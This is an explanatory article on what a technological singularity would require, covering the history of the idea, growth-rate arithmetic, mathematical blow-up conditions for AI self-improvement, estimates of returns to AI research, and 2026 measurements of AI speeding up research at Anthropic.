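# What a technological singularity would require, when it could come, and the case against a near-term takeoff

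## What a technological singularity is and what it would need

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology, driven by artificial intelligence (AI), improves so fast that past rates of change are no longer a guide to the future. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or is undefined. People who expect a technological singularity usually argue that once machines can design better machines, each improvement will speed up the next. Computer scientists, economists and forecasters disagree about whether this feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress, how soon it could do so, and whether the rest of the economy would speed up with it.

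### Origins of the idea

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of the neural networks behind current AI.

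The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for something AI cannot supply. Each machine could be better than the last, but by a smaller margin each time. Good showed that there would be feedback, but its strength has to be measured.

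Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, popularized the word "singularity". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, credited John von Neumann with using it in the 1950s for the accelerating pace of technology. Vinge gave it a narrower meaning: the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded". He drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests each adaptation in the world, whereas people can run "what if" questions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

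Vinge also described how a singularity might fail to happen. Hardware progress would level off because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work behind it, leaving the world with very powerful computers but no runaway progress. His scenario is an early version of the bottleneck arguments economists make today.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point, a long trend in the rate of progress. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, described a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. His date of around 2045 rests largely on extrapolating computer hardware,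 according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Such a trend can stop without any sign in the earlier data, whereas Good at least proposed a cause that researchers can look for.

### Capability, output and infinity

Writers use "singularity" for an explosion in AI capability, for an explosion in economic growth, and for a curve that reaches infinity. Much of the confusion in the debate arises because writers switch between these meanings.

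An intelligence explosion usually means a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. For most purposes they prefer a more testable idea, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

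Explosive growth usually means that total economic output grows by about 30 per cent a year or more, roughly ten times the modern norm. "Takeoff" can mean either the passage from AI at about human level to AI far above it, or the passage to far faster economic growth. A near-term takeoff is one within about ten to fifteen years.

A mathematical singularity is narrower than any of these. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two cases: growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, or output becomes infinite by a particular date. They read Vinge as predicting the infinite case. They think Kurzweil expected the finite one, and he did write that growth rates would "still be finite" even when they looked essentially vertical. A technological singularity does not require infinite output, since growth of 30 per cent a year would be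 enough to make old trends useless as a guide.

Even if an AI's capabilities explode, economic output may not. Aghion and colleagues show this by dividing all work into cognitive and physical tasks and supposing that a self-improving AI becomes unboundedly good at the cognitive ones. If production also requires the physical tasks, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if the AI also finds ways to make physical work vastly more productive, and laws of nature may limit how productive it can become.

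Some economists hold this combination of views. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, yet consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. The people they disagree with tend to accept a longer chain of claims. Williams (2026) sets it out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Only the last claim is about the economy, and a person can reject it while accepting the others.

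### Growth rates and what they add up to

Growth rates are hard to judge by intuition because they compound. Moll and Imas suggest first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the annual growth rate this implies. If income multiplies by *M* over *T* years, the annual growth rate is *M* to the power 1/*T*, minus one. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 per cent a year. A tenfold rise requires 16.6 per cent, and if that pace continued for another 15 years, people would be a hundred times as rich as they are now.

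| Growth per year | Years to double | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 51 times | about 2,600 times |

Growth would also have to rise to the new rate from its current one, and a slow start would mean that later growth had to be faster. If income grew at 2 per cent a year for the first five years, a tenfold rise by year 15 would take nearly 25 per cent a year for the remaining ten.

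Prominent people in the AI industry do predict such rates. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as predicting growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner as predicting 30 per cent or more. Moll and Imas's own baseline is 4 to 5 per cent, which they describe as already massive.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) starts from the fact that US income per person has grown at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that period, and none of them shifted the long-run rate. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent. If so, AI could also bring enormous change and leave the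 growth rate about where it was.

However, the record is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that growth has been steady only in particular countries over a particular period. Growth in world output per person has sped up over the past five centuries, and the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for a change of regime. The earlier inventions also left people doing much of the work, including most of the thinking, so a technology that took over nearly all of it would be a different kind of case. Jones himself considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise the growth rate, though he expects the tasks that resist automation to delay the large gains. Thinking in levels protects against careless talk of 15 or 30 per cent growth, but it has a similar limit, because a person's sense of how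 rich the world could plausibly be in 2041 also comes from a lifetime of 2 per cent growth.

### Two kinds of elasticity

Most arguments about a singularity depend on how strongly one quantity responds to another. Economists measure this with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. If a bakery adds one per cent more working hours without buying another oven, and bakes half a per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to labour is 0.5. For AI, the relevant elasticity is how much faster research goes when the AI systems doing it become one per cent more capable. The feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, can sustain itself only if this response is large enough.

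The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers raise their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by one per cent. Trammell and Korinek give left and right shoes as the extreme case. Nobody wants more left shoes than right shoes, however cheap left shoes become, so the elasticity is zero and the number of pairs depends on whichever shoe is scarcer. If the elasticity is below one, a shortage of either input eventually limits output, but if it is above one, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other.

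Much depends on this number. If thinking and physical work are even loosely like left and right shoes, where one is of little use without the other, the supply of physical work will limit what even unlimited cheap thinking can achieve. The same applies to AI research, where ideas may be of little use without the computing power to test them.

### Six conditions

The hypothesis is easier to assess in pieces. A near-term singularity that reached the whole economy would need all of the following.

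1. Research feedback. AI has to speed up AI research by enough that the gains build on one another. This depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The pace also depends on the generation time, which is how long one full round of AI improving its successor takes.
2. Computing power. There must be enough of it to train new systems, to run them as researchers and to test what they come up with. Better algorithmic efficiency helps here, because a given level of capability then takes less computing power.
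3. Automation of nearly all tasks, physical ones included. An essential task that stays slow or costly is a weak link, and it limits total output however good the other tasks become.
4. Machines that cost less than workers. A firm will not replace an employee with a machine that does the job equally well at twice the price. The automation condition is the point at which the machine becomes the cheaper choice, given wages and machine costs.
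5. Fast adoption. Technologies often spread slowly even when they work and pay for themselves. The delay between a technology becoming available and its wide, productive use is the adoption lag.
6. Growth of factories and spending. Someone has to build the robots, chip plants and power stations, and customers have to buy what they produce.

A capability explosion needs only research feedback and computing power, since it could take place largely inside AI companies and their data centres. An explosion in economic growth needs all six conditions. In theory, economic growth could explode without research feedback. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, full automation of production plus ordinary technological progress is enough to make growth accelerate without limit. But that model starts with machines that can already do everything, and research feedback is needed to develop such machines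 within ten or fifteen years.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold. Automation must be fast and spread across the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. There must be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy economic value. Finally, technology must grow explosively because AI automates research and development. These assumptions largely overlap with the six conditions, but they add cyber incidents and don't list computing power separately. Moll and Imas write that a standard undergraduate growth model produces explosive growth from innocuous-looking numbers, and they do not claim that theory rules out such growth.

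A long list of requirements can make a growth explosion look less likely than it is, if the chances of meeting each one are multiplied as though they were independent. If each of five requirements had an 80 per cent chance of being met, this method would give only about a one-in-three chance of meeting them all. But meeting one requirement raises the chance of meeting others. AI that could take over research and development, for example, would probably also be good at designing robots and at cutting the cost of running them.

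### AI in December 2026

AI can do much more than it could a few years ago. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Earlier in the year AI systems solved another of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, and found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. Williams, who describes these results, also reports measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for certain software tasks that the best AI systems complete half the time. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. The pace has surprised even forecasters with proven records. In 2022 a group of them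 gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached one in July 2025.

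## The mathematics of runaway growth

METR's measurements suggest that AI progress is speeding up. Accelerating growth can follow very different curves, and only some reach infinity in a finite time. The curve depends on how strongly AI advances speed up further AI research. Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion express this feedback as an equation for AI capability and usually leave out the wider economy.

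### The power-law equation

Let *A* be the capability of the best AI systems, measured on some scale. In the most common model, capability improves at a rate equal to a constant times *A* raised to a power:

*dA/dt = kAʳ*

Here *dA/dt* is the rate of improvement, *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* is the strength of the feedback, expressed as an elasticity. In AI research, *r* depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

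Suppose *A* starts at 1, *k* is 1, and time is measured in years. Successive doublings of capability then take the following times.

| Value of *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.83 years | 1.17 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 years | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

When *r* is ½, each doubling takes longer than the last, and capability reaches 36 after ten years. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and capability reaches about 22,000 after ten years. When *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. However many of these times are added together, the total stays below one year, so capability passes every finite level within the year. On a graph, the curve rises ever more steeply towards a vertical line at the one-year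 mark, called a vertical asymptote.

The same happens for every *r* above 1. Each doubling requires twice as large a gain as the last, but improvement is 2ʳ times as fast, so each doubling takes 2/2ʳ times as long as the one before. That factor is less than one when *r* is greater than one, so the doubling times shrink by a fixed proportion and their total is finite.

Growth can reach infinity in finite time even if the exponent *r* is only slightly above 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed that, with the same starting values, an exponent of 1.1 leads to infinity after 10 years and an exponent of 1.01 after 100. The date is therefore extremely sensitive to *r* when *r* is close to 1. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through a case with an exponent of 1.39 and an initial growth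 rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, in which capability becomes infinite after 16.65 months. With an exponent of 1.05, the same formula gives nearly 11 years.

Li and colleagues also varied the exponent over a range based on one published estimate. Capability ran to infinity in 74 per cent of cases. In half of those it did so within about 17 months, but in 15 per cent it took more than five years. They present these numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts.

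### Faster than exponential but always finite

A power law is only one possible form of feedback. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, allows the rate of improvement to be any function of capability, written *f(A)*, and asks which functions lead to infinity. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, starts from the time that each small gain takes, which is the size of the gain divided by the rate of improvement at that level. Adding up these times from the starting level *A₀* all the way to infinity gives

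*t\* = ∫ dA / f(A)*, taken from *A₀* to infinity.

If this total is finite, capability reaches infinity at that date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He adds that *f(A)* must stay above zero at every level, or growth would stall.

Under a power law, any growth faster than exponential meets the blow-up condition, but under other functions it may not. Suppose the rate of improvement is *A* times the logarithm of *A*, and capability starts at 10. It reaches 100 after 0.69 years, 10,000 after another 0.69, and 100 million after another 0.69, with the number of zeros doubling each time. This growth, called doubly exponential, eventually overtakes every exponential curve, yet capability remains finite at every date.

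A small change in the growth equation can determine whether it produces a singularity. Moravec had already noticed that multiplying by the logarithm does not produce one, whereas multiplying by the square of the logarithm does. Kurzweil preferred the milder version. In the online appendix to his book, *SingularityisNear Appendix*, he wrote that infinite knowledge was hard to imagine given apparently finite matter and energy, and that past trends fitted a double exponential.

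Ord suggests that such growth could arise in practice if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grows. With *A* researchers, total progress could then be proportional to *A* log *A*. But he thinks this would happen only under narrow conditions, because duplicated work or a growing shortage of easy ideas would change the growth pattern. If improvements fed back into research instantly, this kind of growth would be little more than a curiosity.

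### The time each round takes

In practice, improvements take time to feed back, because developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. Suppose again that *r* is 2, but that each round of improvement takes a full year. Capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is extraordinarily fast, but capability has only doubled by the end of the first year, when it reached infinity in the continuous equation.

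No function *f(A)*, however steep, can produce a singularity when rounds have a minimum length. Only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. To reach infinity, the rounds themselves must become shorter. Ord proves a theorem about this generation time. When capability grows in rounds, it reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two things are true:

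- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
- The gains in capability add up to more than any finite total. He names this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and their finite gains cannot add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a fixed limit however many generations there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

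Generation times must approach zero fast enough that their total stays finite. Generations lasting 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to two years. If they last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they also approach zero, but their total grows without limit.

Bigger gains per round make growth steeper, but they cannot produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Capability grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity. In another, the *n*th round takes one year divided by *n* to the power 1.01 and adds only 1/*n* to capability. Although the gains keep shrinking, capability becomes infinite after about a hundred years.

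Doubling time is a more familiar statistic, but it doesn't show whether the rounds are getting shorter. If each round multiplies capability by more than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero even when every round takes exactly a year. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

Delay also limits growth in other models. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research, and prove that any delay, however short, removes the singularity. But with an exponent of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of capability still eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would become a millionfold one in 6.4 months, and a trillionfold one 6.4 months later. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses another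 delayed model, finds that more research effort cannot make growth arbitrarily fast unless the interval between successive systems shrinks.

One objection is that some improvements feed back almost at once, and the proof by Li and colleagues does not cover systems with an instant feedback channel. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions, in seconds. Ord accepts that some loops are this fast but doubts that they could sustain an explosion on their own. Rewriting the scaffold does not change the underlying model, so the gains would probably soon run out. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. AI could shorten these delays but probably not eliminate them.

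### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The effect of shrinking rounds is easiest to see in a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, which Ord retells in simplified form. Suppose AI does all the research needed to make computers faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinitely many doublings take four years in total, at which point computer speed is infinite.

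Now suppose that nobody can design and manufacture a new generation of chips in less than three months.

| Doublings completed | Increase in speed | Finished without a floor | Finished with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 3.996 years | 5.25 years |
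| 20 | about 1 million times | 3.999996 years | 7.75 years |

The floor makes no difference for the first 3.75 years. After that, growth becomes an ordinary exponential with four doublings a year. There is no singularity, but each year brings as much progress as eight years did at the original pace. A one-month floor would raise this to 24 years' worth.

The original version, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also took account of money. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years with the existing number of computer scientists, and that steady spending on AI increased that number. Capacity became infinite after 4.62 years at his highest rate of spending, 11.11 years at a tenth of that rate and 21.51 years at a hundredth. Cutting the budget by 99 per cent therefore delayed the date by only about 17 years. Solomonoff thought such infinities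 usually showed that the equations had stopped being valid, but he considered growth by a factor of at least 100 very likely within the 11 years of the middle case.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested whether different assumptions about how knowledge increases computing power lead to a singularity. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Speed then grows exponentially if people work at a steady pace, and reaches a singularity if computers take over the work. He judged this assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. If computing power instead rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, which could happen if computers became both faster and more numerous, there is again a singularity.

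Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Defenders of these models usually mean that the curve could fit well for part of the way, as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later runs short of food. If capability rose a millionfold before the model failed, the model would still have been useful. Likewise, Solomonoff's example with a floor is indistinguishable for nearly four years from the version that ends in infinity.

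### What measurements can show

Observers of a real intelligence explosion would see only a short stretch of the curve. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. This growth is faster than exponential, and under the power-law equation it would imply a singularity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would grow roughly as *e* to the power 0.05*t*², where *t* is the number of months. It would increase about 1,300 times in the first year but never reach infinity.

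More data of this kind would not settle whether capability reaches infinity, because that depends on the whole curve, including levels no system has yet reached. Weak feedback at one level can give way to strong feedback at another. Ord regards a measured elasticity above one as limited evidence for an explosion. Trends in the elasticity and in how far developers can cut generation times also matter.

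Even the simpler task of telling acceleration from steady growth may take a long time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows much more than a real one would. This observer sees every new idea, knows the initial pace, and has to tell steady growth from one specified rate of acceleration with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. If each idea improves capability by 1 per cent, the observer needs about 6.6 months on average, which leaves about ten months before the singularity in their model. If progress comes in a few large leaps that each double capability, the observer needs about 17 months and would probably have one to three months left.

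Claims that AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" may also reflect the choice of scale more than the progress itself. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. Whether growth reaches infinity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm.

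A measure can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. An AI system that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right makes a mistake about once every ten tasks. At 99 per cent it makes one about every hundred, and at 100 per cent the average gap between mistakes is infinite. On a graph of these gaps, progress would look like a singularity, although the system had only gone from very reliable to perfectly reliable. Ord compares this to the singularity that physicists once found at the edge of a black hole, which turned out to come from their choice of coordinates.

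He gives the same warning about METR's measure of task length. An infinite result would mean that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task METR tests, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and other systems could be far more capable. Similarly, many models use computational efficiency for *A*, but even unlimited computing power might not make an AI good at work whose quality can't be checked automatically.

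### How an explosion could unfold and where it could stop

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely to keep growth finite. If each round improves capability by a fixed percentage, he expects an explosion to pass through four phases:

1. Human researchers do nearly all the work, and capability grows exponentially at roughly its historical pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential.
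3. AI does all the research, but the rounds can get no shorter. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, points out that larger gains do not guarantee shorter rounds. Rising computing needs and the effort of checking improvements could also slow later rounds.

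Several things could set the ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Silicon chips and neural networks may both reach their limits well below what physics allows. The available training data may lack information about many fields, especially knowledge that people never put into words. Progress could also stall early if the first self-improving system has flaws it cannot fix. Ord therefore criticises the unstated assumption that an explosion, once started, would end in something close to perfect intelligence.

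The level at which AI capability plateaus may matter more than the exact shape of the curve leading up to it. Ord made this point in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, where he also called an intelligence explosion unlikely but credible. A curve that bends sharply upwards but levels off slightly above current AI would change little, while a plain exponential that doubled every week could change a great deal.

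A literal singularity in general AI capability is therefore very unlikely, since it would require the time each round of research takes to shrink to zero and capability to have no upper limit. The theorem is a strong argument against an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense, but a much weaker one against an explosion in the usual, looser sense. If AI made research ten times as fast, every year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. According to 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson, who has built several models of intelligence explosions, has a more modest rule of thumb of about five years of progress in one year, followed by a plateau. For comparison, the five years to mid-2026 began before the release of ChatGPT.

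## Whether AI research can speed itself up

If AI takes over the research that improves AI, progress could speed up or slow down, depending on the exponent *r* in the power-law equation. Economists and AI researchers have estimated the strength of this feedback from the history of computing and, more recently, from how much AI helps the people who build it. Their estimates concern AI capability rather than economic growth, and most fall close to the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

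### How research effort becomes progress

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Economists call it an idea production function, because it gives the rate at which research produces new ideas:

*dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

*A* is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. *L* is the amount of research effort, and *δ* (delta) is how productive each researcher is. The two exponents represent what Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect" and the "fishing-out effect".

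Researchers each contribute less when they duplicate work or spend time coordinating. The parameter *λ* (lambda), which is at most 1, measures this effect. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

Fishing out means that people find the easy ideas first. *β* (beta) measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. If *β* is zero, a fixed team can keep improving the technology at the same percentage rate every year. If *β* is 0.5, that rate falls by about 30 per cent each time the technology doubles.

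If *β* is above zero, a fixed number of researchers will make slower and slower progress, so steady growth requires research effort to keep growing. With steady growth, each doubling of effort brings *λ/β* doublings of the technology, and this ratio is the return to research.

The best-known evidence for fishing out comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the progress of several technologies with the research effort behind it. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has required ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

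The chip figures do not rule out an intelligence explosion. Over those 40 years or so, transistor counts doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little more than four times. The return to research was therefore nearly five, meaning that each doubling of effort yielded nearly five doublings of transistor counts, even though ideas became much harder to find.

A high return did not make chip progress accelerate, because better chips do not create more chip researchers. Better AI could create more AI researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, so that the amount of research labour equals the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. Replacing *L* with *C × A* gives

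*dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)*

With computing power fixed, this is the power-law equation again, with *r* equal to 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, which means the return to research is above one. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, *r* is 1.1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *β* is 0.7, *r* is 0.9 and each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI is doing all the work.

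Ord points out that this model describes a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of the return to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this test in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and asked whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. To estimate the return, they compared how quickly software improved in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew. Their estimates run from 1 to 4.

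*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists this range alongside estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
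| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central values are above one, and the highest is for language models, the most relevant field. But the ranges are wide, and most extend below one. The figures also come from a period when computing power grew along with the number of researchers. If part of the progress came from running more and bigger experiments, adding AI researchers without adding computing power would achieve less than these returns suggest.

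A return slightly below one would not rule out an explosion, because AI also improves through other loops. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek model these in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They treat research as a network in which progress in one field speeds up others, and add a loop through the wider economy, in which better AI raises output and part of that output pays for more chips, which improve AI further. They arrange the elasticities, which measure how strongly each part of the system speeds up every other part, in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of all the loops together. Progress accelerates if this eigenvalue is above one.

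Software and hardware could sustain acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either field makes that field improve 0.7 per cent faster and the other 0.4 per cent faster. Alone, each field falls short of the 1 per cent speed-up needed to sustain acceleration. But when both improve by 1 per cent, each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, which is above that threshold.

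Feedback loops that run through factories and company budgets take longer than those that run through software, so an explosion that relied on them would be slower. Cunningham and colleagues leave these slower loops out of their calibration partly for this reason.

### How strong the loop is now

All of these tests assume that AI does the research. At present people and AI do it together, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI adds to the joint effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. In their model, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than one: the return to research, the extra research effort from each ECI point, and the ECI points from better algorithms.

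One estimate puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the main research inputs, which are staff and computing power for experiments.

They use 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms on capability. This is how many ECI points an AI system gains when its training computing power increases by a factor of about 2.7, equivalent to 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power.

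The remaining number, the effect of capability on research effort, is the hardest to measure, so they work out how large it would have to be. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles and AI gains 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the next doubling of efficiency requires research effort to double as well. The 4.5 extra points must therefore double research effort, so each point has to add about 15 per cent, continuously compounded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

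The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the next doubling takes longer than the last.

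The true gain is probably even smaller, because the fourfold figure is likely to be too high. Staff were describing their own work, and labour is only one input to research. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. According to a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, people with AI also take on tasks they would previously have skipped, and saving a lot of time on a task of little value adds little to progress.

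People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and judged that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. If the real gain over the 16 points were twofold, each point would add only 4.4 per cent.

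However, 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the company found this work increasingly valuable. Recent gains could therefore be well above 9 per cent. If each of the first ten points had added 2 per cent, for example, the last six would have had to add about 22 per cent each to reach a fourfold gain, and the loop would already have passed the threshold.

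The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and if research inputs still triple, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent implied by the staff survey. But AI coding work is also a research input, and including its rapid growth would lower the return and raise the threshold. The calibration is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak on average in 2025 and early 2026, but it provides much less evidence about the loop at the end of 2026.

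### Measured speed-ups inside AI companies

More recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the staff tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI assistance. They were confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

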